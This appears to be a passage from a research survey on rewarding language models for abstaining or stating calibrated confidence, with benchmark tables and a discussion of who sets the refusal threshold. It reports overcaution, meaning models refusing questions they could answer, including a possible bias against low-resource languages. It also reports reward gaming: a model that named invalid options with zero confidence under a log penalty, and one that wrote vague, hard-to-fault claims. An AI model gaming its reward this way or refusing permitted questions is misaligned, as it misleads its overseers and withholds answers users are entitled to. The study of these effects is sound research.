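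In the reinforcement-learning runs, the model learned to answer or to write "IDK". The other approach left the answering model unchanged. A separate step estimated the chance that its answer was right, and the system showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded $\tau$. The simplest version, a filter, prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true and adjusted the resulting score using 500 graded answers. A more elaborate version, the selector, used a small add-on to the model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to spot correct ones.

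The table averages the results at thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered, then the percentage of those answers that were wrong.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4 / 42.9 | 57.1 / 74.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, one threshold per question | 31.0 / 25.7 | 12.5 / 54.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, three thresholds per question | 27.6 / 22.1 | 10.0 / 48.5 |
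| Filter | 20.2 / 23.0 | 10.7 / 63.6 |
| Selector | 30.9 / 14.5 | 9.5 / 43.0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector and the first reinforcement-learning method answered almost exactly the same share of questions, but the selector's answers were wrong slightly more than half as often. The match is approximate because each figure mixes two thresholds. Still, the selector also beat the filter on both measures, and the score that Terven and colleagues used improved in all three of the selector's training runs.

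Making the penalty depend on the requested threshold improved the score in two of the three reinforcement-learning runs and lowered it in the third. These runs used 504 training questions and took about two hours each, while the selector used 2,000 questions and took about 40 minutes per run. Terven and colleagues point out that their results do not rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning, and TruthRL used a different grader and training set-up.

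Filtering looks like the better first attempt for someone with a small budget, because it leaves the answering model's abilities unchanged and the operator can move the threshold without retraining. But it adds a scoring step to every answer and cannot improve the answers themselves, whereas a search agent in training can learn how to find better evidence and when to give up.

### Rewards for stated confidence

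A reward can also train the model to say how likely its answer is to be right, which leaves the choice of threshold until later. Damani and colleagues introduced one such method, RLCR, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

$$R = v - (q - v)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A model that states a confidence of 0.8 earns $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$ if it is right and $-0.64$ if it is wrong. With a stated confidence of 0.3 it would earn 0.51 or $-0.09$.

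If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $2pq - q^2$, which is highest when $q = p$. At $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 earns an average of 0.36, while stating 0.9 or 0.3 earns 0.27. A model that states $q = p$ earns an average of $p^2$, so it can still increase its reward by giving answers that are more likely to be right.

Other penalties that encourage honesty can favour a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* includes a toy task in which the model had to pick an option. When trained with a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, the model named an invalid option with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it nearly perfect calibration and zero accuracy. Such an answer receives no logarithmic penalty, while an honest attempt at a hard question can lose more in penalties than it gains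 from being right. With the Brier score, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, which is never below zero, and the model reached 34.4 per cent accuracy.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward from the break-even rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one $-1$ and an abstention $2t - 1$, which sets the break-even point at $t$. The system shows the answer when $t$ is at most $q$ and abstains otherwise. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

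$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. These equal the RLCR rewards. Training on stated confidence is therefore like training for every threshold at once, with equal weight on each.

### Telling the model the risk level

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method. They drew a random threshold $t$ for each maths problem, told the model to answer only if its confidence was above $t$, and penalised wrong answers by $t/(1-t)$. Kalai and colleagues had proposed the same instruction for benchmarks. The method did not work on Qwen3 4B. The trained model refused about as often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even when the threshold was zero.

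Terven and colleagues found a similar result. After they trained a model on three thresholds, raising the requested threshold from 65 to 85 per cent lowered the share of TriviaQA questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a control where the reward ignored the requested threshold.

One likely cause is how the algorithms compare responses. If every response in a group is an answer, Terven and colleagues' threshold only shifts the rewards and Wu and colleagues' only widens the gap between them, and neither changes the advantages. The model can learn what the threshold means only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* tries to avoid the problem by using graded answers across questions to find the confidence threshold that allows the most answers within a given error limit. The reward is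 positive for a correct answer above that threshold or a wrong one below it, and negative otherwise. Its size grows with the distance between the confidence and the threshold.

Stated confidence worked much better for Wu and colleagues. They measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On 100 very hard maths problems, the figure was 0.72 before training, 0.79 after training for accuracy alone and 0.90 with the Brier reward. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the Brier reward, at 39.5 per cent against 36.1 per cent with the accuracy-only reward. Gains were similar on two further sets of competition problems. Because the measure uses no threshold, a model cannot raise it by refusing more. This is good evidence that a reward can improve a model's judgement of its own answers, at least on the kind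 of task it trained on.

PPO provides a confidence estimate with less compute, because its value function already predicts whether a response will earn the reward. Using the prediction at the last token gave 0.88 on the same problems.

### Measured costs on other tasks

The effect of training on other abilities varies with the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested Qwen3 8B on ten benchmarks of general ability after training it with the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. The average rose from 61.6 to 62.2. When they trained the model with a reward based on the share of claims the documents support, the average fell to 59.6, and a score for open-ended chat fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model trained with this second reward had learned to write vague statements that were hard to fault.

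The comparison may make the binary reward look better than it is. Chen and colleagues stopped training when any benchmark had fallen by more than 10 per cent, so the experiment's design limited the losses. The rival method's chat score still fell by 23 per cent, which suggests that the rule did not limit both methods' losses equally. With a weak KL penalty, the binary reward also led the model to write very short and uninformative answers.

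On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the trained model declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per cent, while correct ones fell only from about 20 to 18. When Chen and colleagues made the model answer every question, its accuracy was 20.2 per cent before training and 20.6 after, so the trained model had not lost the answers it withheld. This is a useful check for any method, since withheld knowledge is easier to recover than lost knowledge.

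The drawbacks of a fixed ternary reward were greater in new subjects. Gao and colleagues trained two models on Natural Questions and tested them on BioASQ (biomedical questions), BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school maths), always without documents. Each cell shows the percentages of correct answers, refusals and wrong answers.

| Model and test | Before training | Ternary reward | KARL |
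|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, BioASQ | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |
| Llama 8B, BBH | 64.3 / 2.1 / 33.6 | 53.4 / 28.1 / 18.5 | 62.5 / 11.3 / 26.2 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 83.7 / 0.5 / 15.8 | 85.5 / 3.0 / 11.5 | 86.1 / 1.3 / 12.6 |
| Qwen 7B, BBH | 67.5 / 5.8 / 26.7 | 61.5 / 15.6 / 22.9 | 67.8 / 7.4 / 24.8 |

On BioASQ the ternary reward removed almost all of Llama's errors but lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points, a loss many people would accept in medicine. The trade was poor on BBH, where Qwen lost 6.0 points of correct answers to avoid 3.8 points of wrong ones. Accuracy on school maths hardly fell. KARL kept more correct answers on all four tests, but it also left more errors.

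Confidence scores have a different transfer problem. Terven and colleagues fitted their selector to TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open. It still ranked good answers above bad ones fairly well, scoring 0.79 on the same scale, where chance is 0.5. But with the threshold at 85 per cent, only 66 per cent of the answers it released were right, and the system would have scored better by refusing everything. Strict grading explains part of this. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. The sample was not random, so it can't show how much higher the true figure is.

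Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested their maths-trained model on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Its score for ranking good answers above bad ones rose from 0.56 to 0.70 without any training on facts, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 46 points on average. They call this calibration comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, two leading models of 2025. Gemini's gap was similar, at 45 points, but Grok 4's was only 31.

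### Suspected costs

Zhang and colleagues warn that AWA-RL may refuse more often on subjects where models are weak, such as minority cultures and languages with little training text, because its reward for abstaining rises as the model's success rate falls. Any break-even rule has this effect, since it trains the model to decline when it is unlikely to be right. Speakers of some languages could then receive "not enough information" for questions that the documents answer. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

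The results are also uneven across datasets. MuSiQue is harder than 2WikiMultiHopQA, and without an abstention reward the model got 60 per cent of its questions wrong, compared with 38 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a warm start, the model refused only 14 per cent of the MuSiQue questions and got 47 per cent wrong, while on 2WikiMultiHopQA it refused 34 per cent and got 15 per cent wrong. So the users who get the most refusals need not be those with the hardest questions, and some may get confident errors instead. A fair test across languages would use translations of the same questions and documents, and report wrongful refusals and wrong answers for each language.

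Transfer between kinds of missing evidence is also largely untested. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Rajapakse and de Rijke train their models on chains with just one document missing, so the refusals their models learn may not carry over to that case or to documents that conflict.

### Evidence from deployed models

The experiments above used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest deployed models may behave differently. Zhao and colleagues gave documents to DeepSeek-chat, a commercial model, and reported its refusal rates. Luo and colleagues also supplied documents and tested newer models, but their results do not separate refusals from errors.

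Wu and colleagues' SimpleQA results cover more of the leading models, all from 2025 and answering from memory. Ranking is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and the last column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Correct | Ranking | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.56 | 45 points |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.66 | 31 points |
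| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 30.8% | 0.78 | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | 29.9% | 0.75 | 32 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most answers right, but a cut-off on its stated confidence would discard answers almost at random. GPT-5 got fewer right but would benefit much more from a cut-off. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a large model would replace wrong answers with refusals.

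These differences don't show which rewards the developers used, because a commercial model's behaviour also depends on its training examples, human preference ratings, system prompt and settings. Switching on thinking in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reduced the confidence gap by more than a third without any change of reward. To isolate a reward's effect, a researcher has to train the same starting model twice and change only the reward, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial model.

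### Who should choose the threshold

When the reward builds in a fixed threshold, the developer decides by default how many correct answers to give up for each error avoided. There are reasons to leave that choice with the developer, who can test one setting thoroughly before release, knows the model's error rates better than its users do, and can protect people who didn't ask the question but would be harmed by a wrong answer. The drawback is that the same tradeoff then applies to every use of the model, and changing it means training again.

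A deployer, such as a hospital or law firm that builds on the model, knows what questions its users ask and how much harm an error would do. It can also grade a few hundred answers. Terven and colleagues' results make a strong case for setting the threshold locally, because a threshold that worked on one set of questions failed on another. Refitting the confidence scale to local questions requires estimating only two numbers. But a small deployer may have no graded answers, and a deployer that sells a chatbot may prefer a confident product to a careful one.

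Users know how they will use an answer, so they can judge how much risk of error to accept. Someone who plans to check a date anyway can tolerate a guess, but someone about to sign a contract cannot. Rewards for stated confidence and for coverage at a chosen risk both aim to let users set that risk. At present, users would have less control than they seemed to. Models trained to obey a stated threshold barely responded to it, and a user who asked for 85 per cent certainty on NQ-Open would have received answers that were right two times in three.

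On this evidence, the threshold for abstaining should be mainly the deployer's choice, provided the deployer tests it on its own questions. The developer should train a model whose confidence separates good answers from bad, and publish how well it does so. Deployers could safely let users choose a more cautious setting than the default. Whether users should also be able to choose a less cautious one depends on who else an error would harm.
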